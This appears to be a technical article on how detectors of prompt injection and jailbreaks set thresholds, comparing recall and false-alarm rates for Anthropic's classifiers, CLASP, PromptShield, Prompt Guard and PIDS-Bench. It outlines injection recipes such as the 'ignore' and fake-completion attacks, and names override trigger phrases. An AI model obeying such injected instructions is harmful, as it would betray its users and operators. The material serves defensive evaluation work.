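| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as reimplemented | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
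| Single classifier reading whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final version's refusal rate was 0.050%, about a third lower than the reimplemented system's 0.073%. The two intermediate systems had even lower rates. The systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so small differences in these rates mean little, and the final version's clear improvement is that it uses less compute.

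The last column measures robustness rather than recall, because its denominator is every query the red-teamers submitted while searching for a high-risk jailbreak. A high-risk jailbreak is a strategy that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The counts are also very small. With one success in 198,000 queries, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

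Cunningham and colleagues give no recall for either stage of the production filter. Their nearest figure is for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat. On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, it had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. A probe that only escalates exchanges to the second stage can use a lower threshold, so it should miss fewer attacks.

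### How the rates multiply

In a cascade, the filter refuses an exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it. The share refused is the product of the two rates:

refused = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges refused

The first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges and 0.05% are ultimately refused, so the second stage must refuse about 0.9% of what it receives. Out of a million exchanges, 55,000 get a second check and 500 end in refusal. If the probe refused everything it flagged, there would be 110 times as many refusals.

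Recall multiplies in the same way. If the probe escalates 99% of attacks and the second stage flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of attacks. The 99% and 95% figures are assumptions for illustration. The table also uses an assumed attack rate of one in 10,000 exchanges.

| | Total | Escalated | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks (assumed) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Benign exchanges | 999,900 | 54,901 | 406 |
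| All exchanges | 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 500 |
| Share that are attacks | 0.01% | 0.18% | 19% |

Only about one escalated exchange in 550 is an attack. That precision would be far too low for a filter that refused on the first flag, but this one sends flagged exchanges to a second classifier, which runs on 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic puts the extra compute for the whole system at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

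The second stage only checks inputs that the probe flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the probe's. If the probe catches 90% of attacks, the cascade catches at most 90%, even with a perfect second stage. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to flag nearly all attacks.

The 95% in the example is the second stage's recall on escalated attacks only. If a developer measured 95% on all attacks instead, the cascade's recall depends on how many misses the two stages share. It is 95% if the second stage would also miss every attack the probe missed, and 94% if the two sets of misses don't overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. This helps when the system averages the two scores, since one can offset errors in the other, but averaging cannot detect an attack that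 the probe never escalated.

### Putting a price on the two errors

An operator who can put a price on both errors can choose the threshold directly. With base rate π, the expected cost per input is

(1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss.

On the ROC plot, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

m = [(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm] / [π × cost of a miss].

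Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call this an iso-performance line. Lines nearer the top left of the plot have lower costs, so the best operating point is where the ROC curve touches the highest such line. On a smooth, concave curve, the slope at this point is m. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the same slope from a cap on total cost.

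The slope, m, is the number of percentage points of recall that a lower threshold must add for each extra point of FPR to be worthwhile. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, then m = 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 10,000), or almost exactly 1. The rarity of attacks offsets the greater harm of a miss, so the operator should accept one more point of FPR for each extra point of recall.

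The same base rate gives these choices for the earlier detector with ten attacks and twenty benign inputs:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Slope m | Best threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.92 | 40% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.62 or 0.41 | 80% or 90% | 10% or 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 100% | 35% |

Raising the weight of a miss from 10,000 to 20,000 false alarms moves the best recall to 100%, and lowering it to 1,000 moves the best recall to 40%. Someone who has no idea where in this range the weight should be can't use the rule to choose between these thresholds.

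The rule can also change which detector ranks higher. In the first section's example, the first detector has 95% recall and a 2% FPR, and the second has 70% recall and a 0.1% FPR. When one input in a thousand is an attack, the second has a much higher F1, but the first has a lower expected cost if a miss costs more than about 76 false alarms. Provost and Fawcett conclude that one classifier is better without qualification only if it dominates the other over the whole performance space. *Partial VOROS* (2025) builds a similar cost-aware metric, with a parameter for the relative cost of the two errors.

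In Anthropic's cascade, an escalated benign exchange has less than a 1% chance of ending in refusal. Leaving compute aside, a false alarm by the probe is therefore about a hundredth as bad as a refusal. If m would be 1 for a detector that refuses immediately, it is about 0.01 for the probe, so escalating one more percentage point of benign traffic is worthwhile if it adds just 0.01 points of recall.

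In practice, the base rate is uncertain, and there is no agreement on how much worse a successful weapons-related jailbreak is than a false alarm. Fixing recall at 99% avoids having to state that ratio but still implies one. For a given base rate, the slope of the ROC curve at 99% recall determines the ratio at which that threshold would be best.

### The price of 99% recall in CLASP

For some detectors, gaining the last few points of recall greatly increases false positives. Le Mercier and colleagues built CLASP to find individual tokens that poison a state space model's memory. It runs text through Mamba, a model of this type, and summarises the activations at each token as 409 numerical features. A classifier based on decision trees turns these into a score. A smaller version keeps the 200 most informative features.

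The data come from 2,483 résumés, each in three copies: one clean, one with one or two malicious strings from a list of 15, and one with harmless strings of similar form in the same places. About 0.5% of all tokens are malicious. Le Mercier and colleagues first used the threshold with the highest F1, then lowered it until token-level recall reached 99%. The table below is for the version with 200 features, and its last column is calculated from the precision and the share of malicious tokens.

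| Malicious strings left out of training | Precision at best F1 | Precision at 99% recall | FPR at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 73% | 0.2% |
| One string (average of 15 runs) | 94% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Cluster of commands to forget or ignore | 90% | 0.8% | 67% |
| Cluster of fake system and error messages | 86% | 10% | 5% |
| Cluster of control tokens and claims of deletion | 83% | 1.1% | 46% |

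Precision falls from 94% to 25% as recall rises from 88% to 99%. Because benign tokens outnumber malicious ones by almost 190 to one, a precision of 25% corresponds to an FPR of only about 1.5%. By the cost rule, the trade is worthwhile if missing a malicious token is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The 25% is an average, and precision varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With all 409 features, precision falls much less, from 97% to 81%.

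The extra features do not help when a whole cluster of strings is missing from training. With either version, reaching 99% recall on two of the three clusters means flagging roughly half to two thirds of all benign tokens. Almost every document would then contain a flagged token, so a second stage would have to process nearly all of them. A permissive threshold works in a cascade only if the first stage still separates attacks from ordinary text at that threshold.

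Le Mercier and colleagues suggest training on more kinds of malicious string, or flagging whole documents and using token scores only to examine them afterwards. Documents are easier to flag correctly because a single high-scoring token is enough. At the threshold with the best F1, CLASP caught 99.4% of poisoned documents when its training included all the strings. When training excluded the cluster of control tokens and claims of deletion, it still missed 17% of poisoned documents and flagged about 9% of harmless ones.

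These figures also depend on thresholds that the researchers tuned separately for each experiment. A token threshold of 0.025 gave 99% recall when all the strings were in the training data, but the threshold had to be almost zero to reach the same recall when a cluster was left out. An operator who had settled on 0.025 could not tell that recall on a new kind of string was below 99%.

### When attackers adapt

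Evaluators can measure recall only on the attacks in their test set, and attackers who adapt to the detector will push its recall below that figure.

This is a good reason to distrust the FPR at a fixed recall as a forecast, but it applies equally to recall at a fixed FPR, which also depends on the attacks in the test set. New attacks lower recall but leave the FPR unchanged if the operator has fixed the FPR, whereas if the operator has fixed recall, they make the recall used to set the threshold unreliable. The FPR at a fixed recall is still useful for comparing detectors on the same attacks, and it can rule out a detector that raises too many false alarms even when it only has to catch familiar attacks.

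As attacks change, an operator can also add new successful ones to the set used to set the first-stage threshold. Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers must supplement automated tests with regular human red-teaming, because relying on synthetic benchmarks can lead them to overfit to a limited set of cases. The main drawback of lowering the first-stage threshold is some extra second-stage checks, but lowering it helps only if the probe scores the new attacks higher than most benign traffic.

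Results also depend on how hard red-teamers try. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every target question past the first cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test CLASP against attackers who knew about it, so its 99% recall applies only to a fixed list of strings.

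## Holding false alarms low: PromptShield and Prompt Guard

Fixing recall makes sense when a miss is irreversible and a flag only leads to a second check. When a flag means refusal, the operator usually wants to decide first how many harmless requests it can tolerate refusing. A company that receives a million harmless requests a day and can tolerate refusing 1,000 of them needs an FPR of at most 0.1%. It can calculate this limit without knowing anything about its attackers.

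Benign inputs are also much easier to collect than attacks. An operator's own logs hold plenty of them, in the same mix as the operator's traffic. Attacks are rare, somebody has to find and label them, and next month's attacks may look different.

Logs do contain a few attacks, which matters when the target FPR is strict. Suppose 0.1% of logged inputs are attacks and the detector catches 90% of them. A threshold that flags 1% of the log then has a true FPR of 0.91%, close to the 1% target. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the log has a true FPR of only about 0.01%, because most of the inputs it flags are attacks. The operator has to remove the attacks from the sample or accept lower recall than the target FPR would allow.

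Several recent evaluations fix the FPR for these reasons, but at different levels. Liu reports recall at 1% FPR because an agent's detector sees far more benign tool outputs than injected ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses 1%, 5% and 10%, and *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests content-moderation filters, uses 1% and 5%. Fixing the FPR requires benign test inputs. *ExpGuard* cannot do so for prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, because they are all harmful and the FPR is therefore undefined.

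Evaluations need to state the FPR, even if they give the threshold. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) cuts a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of windows, as it does with the number of an agent's tool outputs. With an FPR of 1% per window and independent errors, a benign 2,000-word document of 402 windows has a 98% chance of being flagged. The paper therefore recommends reporting recall at a stated FPR and naming the benign texts used to set it.

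### The precedent in membership inference

The practice came to injection detection partly from research on privacy. In membership inference, an attacker uses a classifier to guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A false positive is a record wrongly identified as training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge these classifiers by their true-positive rate at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

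Most earlier work measured accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues give a hypothetical example where this measure is misleading. One tool identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

The paper also gives a real example, a simple method that guesses a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, this method was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified none of the training images.

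Carlini and colleagues preferred these rates to precision because the share of a population that is in the training data is usually unknown. They also advised researchers to publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, since on linear axes everything below 1% FPR takes up only a hundredth of the plot's width. *LeakBoost* (2026) still describes the low-FPR measure as the convention in membership inference, and adds the area under the low-FPR part of the curve.

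The analogy with detectors is imperfect because a privacy attacker can act on only the most confident guesses and lose little by ignoring the rest, while a detector's operator is harmed by every attack that gets through. Recall of 10% at a low FPR is therefore a success for the privacy attacker but close to a failure for the operator. Carlini and colleagues also note that designing for low false-positive rates was already typical in many areas of computer security, as Axelsson's work on intrusion detection illustrates.

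### PromptShield's benchmark and detector

In *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues propose choosing an injection detector's threshold from a target FPR. They believe they were the first to propose this, and Liu cites their paper as a precedent. Meta had published a recall at 1% FPR for its own detector in 2024, but *PromptShield* compared several developers' detectors at four fixed FPRs, from 1% down to 0.05%.

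Jacob and colleagues wanted a detector that would suit both application developers, who screen only their own application's queries, and model providers, whose traffic also includes ordinary chat. Their benchmark therefore includes benign chat and benign application queries, which combine a developer's instruction with data. All the injections are in application queries.

They built most of the injections from four recipes:

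- The naive attack adds a new instruction to the end of the data.
- The ignore attack first tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- The completion attack first supplies a plausible answer to the original task, so that the model moves on to the next one.
- The combined attack uses both the fake answer and the request to ignore earlier instructions.

The training and evaluation data come from different datasets and use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction, but both use the same attack recipes. The evaluation therefore tests new wording and new host texts more than new kinds of attack.

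The main detector is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples with about equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. Jacob and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on the same data, then tested all the detectors on about 24,000 examples. The table gives recall at each FPR.

| Detector | AUROC | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
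| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large (751M) | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base (223M) | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa-v3-base (184M) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

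Even the best detector loses half its recall when FPR drops from 1% to 0.05%, although its AUROC is almost perfect. DeBERTa's zero in the last column means no usable threshold reached the target FPR, presumably because too many benign inputs tied at the top score.

Results at the strictest FPRs depend on very few inputs. Even if all 24,000 examples had been benign, an FPR of 0.05% would allow only 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues found that these results varied with the random choice of validation data. They write that training on 20,000 examples gave the best results on every measure, but at 0.05% FPR the version trained on 5,000 had higher recall, 50.7% against 47.5%, a difference that may be due to chance.

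Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the evaluation data, which they regret, and they advise others to use validation data. They accepted any threshold whose FPR was within 25% of the target. They also removed from the benign chat everything that an automated moderation tool rated even slightly toxic, although by their definition a rude or harmful request without an injection is benign. A provider's real traffic contains such requests, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how often the detector would flag them.

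Training on chat data reduced false alarms on chat but also reduced detection of injections in application queries. With thresholds set on application queries alone for a 0.05% FPR, a version trained without chat flagged 0.32% of benign chat inputs, compared with 0.06% for the full version. On application queries, the version trained without chat caught 70.9% of injections and the full version caught 53.7%. A developer who screens only one application's queries could reasonably prefer the version trained without chat.

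### Two tests of the first Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard in 2024 as a small open model that gives each input separate probabilities of being benign, an "injection" or a "jailbreak". Meta uses "injection" for any out-of-place command in a document and "jailbreak" for an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's report on security tests of its Llama 3 models, Prompt Guard detected 71.4% of indirect injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

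Jacob and colleagues got a much lower figure on their own benchmark.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.03% |

At its default threshold, Prompt Guard wrongly blocked almost 3% of harmless inputs, a rate that PromptShield considers too high for any model provider to accept. Cutting the FPR to about 1% required raising the threshold almost to its maximum, which reduced an already low recall by nearly half.

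Harder attacks explain only part of the gap between 71.4% and 12.8%. Meta's benign examples were documents similar to the attacked ones but without an injection, whereas *PromptShield* adds ordinary chat and application queries that contain legitimate instructions. The two tests also scored different outputs. According to the model's documentation page, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta's 71.4% figure is based on counting an input as caught if the detector labels it either "injection" or "jailbreak". Jacob and colleagues used only the "jailbreak" probability, after Meta's developers told them that this label was closer to their definition of an injection.

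That choice probably lowered recall on naive attacks, which add a command without trying to override anything. Using both labels would have caused false alarms, because the detector labelled even "hello!" an injection. Meta recommends the "injection" label only for third-party content, where no instructions should appear. *PromptShield* gives the detector the developer's instruction and the third-party data as one text, so neither setting suits that input well. The 12.8% is a fair estimate for an operator who screens whole queries, but a less useful one for an operator who screens only retrieved documents.

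Meta reported recall and FPR for Prompt Guard because neither depends on the base rate. But it let the FPR vary from 0.4% to 5.3% across its five test sets, so the recalls are not directly comparable. On unfamiliar jailbreaks, for example, the detector had a recall of 97.5% at an FPR of 3.9%.

### What Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2

Meta now tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes. The new models are meant to detect only explicit attempts to override instructions. Meta dropped the separate "injection" label because it found the category too broad to be useful. It also changed the training to penalise overconfident "benign" predictions on benign prompts, aiming to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

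Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation page for the larger model, gives these results on English jailbreaks:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

Recall at 1% FPR rises from 21.2% to 97.5%, while AUROC rises by only 0.011. The first row also shows how steep a ROC curve can be: Prompt Guard 1 has only 21.2% recall at 1% FPR, but its AUROC of 0.987 implies at least 86% recall at 5% FPR, so an evaluator who allowed 5% false alarms would have thought it a good detector.

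Meta's later figure for Prompt Guard 1 is also much nearer to Jacob and colleagues' 12.8% than to the original 71.4%, although all three come from different data. Nobody outside Meta can check the new results, because the benchmark is private. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, the paper that introduced the new models, say it consists of datasets absent from Prompt Guard's training. They give no figures for rival detectors on it, on the grounds that they chose the data to be unfamiliar to their own. (The paper prints the larger model's AUROC as 0.98, probably a misprint for 0.998.)

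Meta did compare its detectors with other developers' on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel and banking tasks while some tool outputs contain injections. Here it held the harm from false alarms constant differently, by setting each detector's threshold so that the agents completed 3% fewer tasks. At those thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4% and Prompt Guard 1 67.6%. The best detector from another developer, ProtectAI's, prevented 22.2%.

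Operators can easily interpret a limit on lost tasks, but it doesn't convert directly into an FPR. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted a false alarm only if it stopped a task the agent would otherwise have completed, and without any detector the agents completed just 47.7% of tasks. In a second test, at a threshold that lost about 1.5% of completed tasks, the larger model cut the attack success rate by 57%, from 17.6% to 7.5%. The researchers caution that this test mainly covers one narrow style of attack. In Liu's independent tests on agents' tool outputs, the larger model's recall at 1% FPR was between 58% and 79%.

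### When ROC curves cross

Fixing recall and fixing the FPR give the same ranking if one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, they may not. Suppose detector A has 99% recall at 5% FPR but 40% at 0.1%, while detector B has 90% and 80%. These are the results for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks:

| Detector and FPR | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged |
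|---|---|---|
| A at 5% | 990 | 49,950 |
| B at 5% | 900 | 49,950 |
| A at 0.1% | 400 | 999 |
| B at 0.1% | 800 | 999 |

An evaluator who fixes recall at 99% prefers A, because B still misses 10% of attacks at 5% FPR and would need a higher FPR to reach 99%. One who fixes the FPR at 0.1% prefers B, which catches twice as many attacks as A at that rate.

Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the operator does with flagged inputs. Running A at a 5% false-positive rate instead of B at 0.1% catches 190 more attacks but flags 48,951 more benign inputs, or about 258 for each extra attack. That could be a good trade if flagged inputs go to a second classifier, but it is hard to defend if the system refuses every flagged input.

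In *PromptShield*, the ranking of detectors can change from one low FPR to another, so it depends on which rate the evaluator picks. FLAN-T5-base catches 70.7% of attacks at 1% FPR, compared with 55.6% for FLAN-T5-large, but at 0.1% the larger model catches 40.6% and the smaller one 34.7%. Jacob and colleagues write that InjecGuard beats Prompt Guard at low FPRs despite its lower AUROC, which is true at 1%, 0.5% and 0.05% but not at 0.1%. Some of these reversals could be noise, because there are so few false alarms at the strictest rates.

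Shire and Kim found a reversal over a wider range of FPRs. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa detector generally ranked inputs better than their DistilBERT one, but below 10% FPR its partial AUROC was 0.850, against 0.937 for DistilBERT. Publishing the whole ROC curve, or recall at several FPRs, lets readers who can tolerate different false-alarm rates see such reversals.

### Precision at fixed recall in OpenAI's guardrail table

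OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, reports results under both conventions. The guardrail checks an agent's actions as well as its inputs, by asking a language model whether the agent's tool calls and the data they return fit the user's request. The model returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alarm when the confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contained a mismatched call or output.

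For the fixed-recall side, OpenAI reports precision instead of FPR. This brings back the dependence on class mix, because precision at 95% recall still counts false alarms from however many benign examples the test set happens to contain. A reader who knows the base rate π can recover the FPR by rearranging the formula for precision:

FPR = π/(1 − π) × recall × (1 − precision)/precision

In a balanced set, the first factor is 1. For gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest of the older models, precision at 95% recall is 0.695. The FPR is therefore 0.95 × 0.305/0.695, or about 42%. The table applies the same conversion to every model.

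| Model | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | FPR at 95% recall (converted) | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 1.000 | 0% | 99.8% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.9987 | 0.996 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 1.000 | 0% | 99.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 1.000 | 0% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0.695 | 42% | 0% |

The precision of 0.695, or about seven genuine alarms in ten, comes from a test in which half the conversations were attacks. With the same recall and FPR, precision would be 0.20 if one conversation in ten were an attack, and about 0.002 if one in a thousand were. Readers also need the class mix to work out the FPR from precision and recall. At the same recall, a precision of 0.695 means that the detector flags about two in five benign conversations in OpenAI's test, but it would mean an FPR of only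 4.6% on a set with one attack in ten.

The zeros in the converted column mean no false alarms among 500 benign conversations, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.6%.

gpt-4.1-nano has zero recall at a 1% FPR despite an AUROC of 0.943. That FPR allows five false alarms among 500 benign conversations, so at least six of them must have matched or exceeded the highest attack score. The model most likely gave the same top confidence to a few benign conversations and many attacks.

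OpenAI's other figures support this. The model's precision at 80% recall is 0.982. If OpenAI scored all 1,000 conversations and measured this precision at an actual threshold, it is only consistent with eight false alarms and between 425 and 449 attacks caught. The model would then catch at least 85% of attacks at an FPR of 1.6%, but none at 1%. The last column therefore makes the detector look useless, even though it would be fairly good for an operator who can accept three more false alarms per 500 benign conversations.

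## A high F1 score that hides blocked harmless prompts: PIDS-Bench

A low false-positive rate (FPR) in testing carries over to real use only if the benign test inputs resemble what users type. Most harmless prompts look nothing like an attack, so a detector can have a low FPR on them and still block nearly everyone who asks how prompt injection works. Harmless prompts that share words or structure with attacks, called hard benign prompts, therefore need a separate test set.

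### NotInject

Li and Liu (2024) introduced such a test, NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They compared word frequencies in attack and benign datasets, then used GPT-4o-mini and three human raters to pick the words most typical of attacks, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around these trigger words, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The set has 339 prompts, split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words.

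Because every prompt is benign, accuracy on NotInject is simply one minus the FPR. The table converts Li and Liu's accuracies into error rates.

| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on other benign prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset's detector | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
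| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged 336 of the 339 prompts. Li and Liu compare the accuracies with 50%, which they describe as random guessing. This is a poor baseline because the set contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would be 100% accurate. Llama Guard 3 comes close to this, with a nearly perfect score on NotInject but a recall of 28%. The FPR on hard benign prompts therefore means little without the recall at the same threshold.

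Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate over-blocking in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. The peer-reviewed version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the NotInject test but renames the detector.

### What PIDS-Bench contains

A language model wrote all of NotInject's prompts and was told to use trigger words. PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's benchmark, adds prompts from public collections. Its main corpus has 35,000 inputs, about half of them attacks, with 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. All rewordings of one source example stay in the same split, so a detector cannot score well by recognising a paraphrase of a training example.

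Five further sets test particular weaknesses. They cover hard benign prompts, disguised attacks, specialised subject matter, unusual formatting and the separate types of attack. The hard benign set has 1,472 prompts from two sources:

- 872 come from three public corpora, mostly from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, such as security, system prompts or instructions, without looking at any detector's output.
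- 600 are prompts written for the purpose, in eight equal groups that include security education, guardrail design and harmless role-play.

Mislabelled attacks could inflate the FPR on this set, but an audit found few. The first author checked 200 of the prompts and judged three not clearly benign. A second annotator, working blind, agreed on 199.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main corpus. One is a logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies (TF-IDF), and the other two are fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3. They trained each one five times with different random seeds. For each run, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the validation data. They also report results at a common threshold of 0.5:

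| Detector | F1 on test set | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, hard benign from public corpora | FPR, hard benign written for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa has the best F1 and blocks only about one in 80 ordinary benign inputs, but it blocks nearly a third of the hard benign prompts from public corpora (95% interval 28.8% to 34.2%). The F1 score cannot reflect this because the test set contains few such prompts.

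A prompt's wording explains part of the problem. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts from public corpora that had an explicit instruction pattern, such as "act as a", and 25% of the rest. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the test attacks but flagged 23% of the hard benign set. Formatting makes the problem worse. When Shire and Kim wrapped 333 hard benign prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or added an official-looking prefix, DeBERTa flagged 81% of the resulting prompts.

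The ordinary and hard benign inputs may also differ in style. GPT-4o-mini reworded every ordinary benign input from the public corpora, whereas the LMSYS prompts in the hard set are in the users' own words. A detector could have learned to associate polished text with harmless inputs. But DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of benign medical inputs and 1% of financial ones, which suggests that style isn't the only reason detectors block harmless prompts. Running the detectors on unedited LMSYS prompts about ordinary topics would test the effect of style directly.

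Two general safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, flagged 15% and 18% of the whole set of hard benign prompts, compared with 38% for DeBERTa. Shire and Kim take this as a sign that training specifically on injections causes over-blocking. But the two classifiers caught only 37% and 42% of the test attacks at their default settings, and a detector that flags less of everything will have fewer false alarms. The comparison would need to be at equal recall to support their explanation.

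### Trying every threshold

Shire and Kim swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for each detector and seed to see whether raising it would help. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the test set and an FPR of at most 10% on the hard benign prompts from public corpora. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and it was 24.1% for TF-IDF. The best single run, from DistilBERT, had an FPR of 12.3%.

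The F1 condition sets a minimum recall. With no false alarms on the test set, F1 equals 2r/(1 + r) for a recall of r, so an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90.5%. An operator willing to miss more attacks could block fewer harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the hard benign prompts themselves, DistilBERT could meet a false-positive limit of 10%, or even 5%, on the whole hard set with a recall of 78.9%.

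PIDS-Bench gives two figures for DeBERTa in that second analysis that are difficult to reconcile. It reports that DeBERTa meets the 10% limit with a recall of up to 92.2%, but also that the lowest FPR it can reach with a recall of at least 50% is 15.5%. The two figures may come from different training runs. If DeBERTa did reach 92.2% recall within the limit and also flagged 1% of ordinary benign inputs, its F1 would be about 0.955, and it would satisfy both of the original conditions.

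The sweep may also have missed useful thresholds because its steps were too large. If it used the same steps of 0.002 as the tuning, it tried nothing between 0.998 and 1, the range that contained Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.99988. In one of the DeBERTa runs, 32% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or more, and many attacks probably scored even higher. A sweep over the detector's own scores would test every threshold that changes the results.

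### Why the tuned threshold moves

The five DeBERTa runs differed only in their random seed, but the thresholds that gave each run its highest validation F1 were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664. DeBERTa's F1 on the test set varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 between runs.

This happens because the detector gives most inputs a score close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.904 changes the decision on only a few inputs. With about 2,000 attacks and 2,000 benign inputs in the validation set and an F1 near 0.988, one more or one fewer error changes F1 by about 0.00025. Missing one more attack while avoiding one false alarm leaves F1 almost unchanged. The search still has to return a single threshold, so its choice depends on a handful of validation inputs.

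*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that the best threshold for F1 cannot exceed 0.5 when each score is the true probability that the input is an attack. The numerator of F1 is 2TP, and the denominator is the number of attacks plus the number of flagged inputs. Flagging one more input, with a probability p of being an attack, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the detector can reach, or about 0.494 for DeBERTa. A tuned threshold of 0.904 means that the scores are not true probabilities, that the validation sample was too small to locate the optimum, or both.

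Overconfidence and a flat F1 curve both seem to contribute to the instability here. Shire and Kim found that DeBERTa was overconfident and corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, here about 2. On the corrected scale, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 become roughly 0.09 and 0.75. That range is narrower but still very wide, so most of the instability comes from the flat F1 curve.

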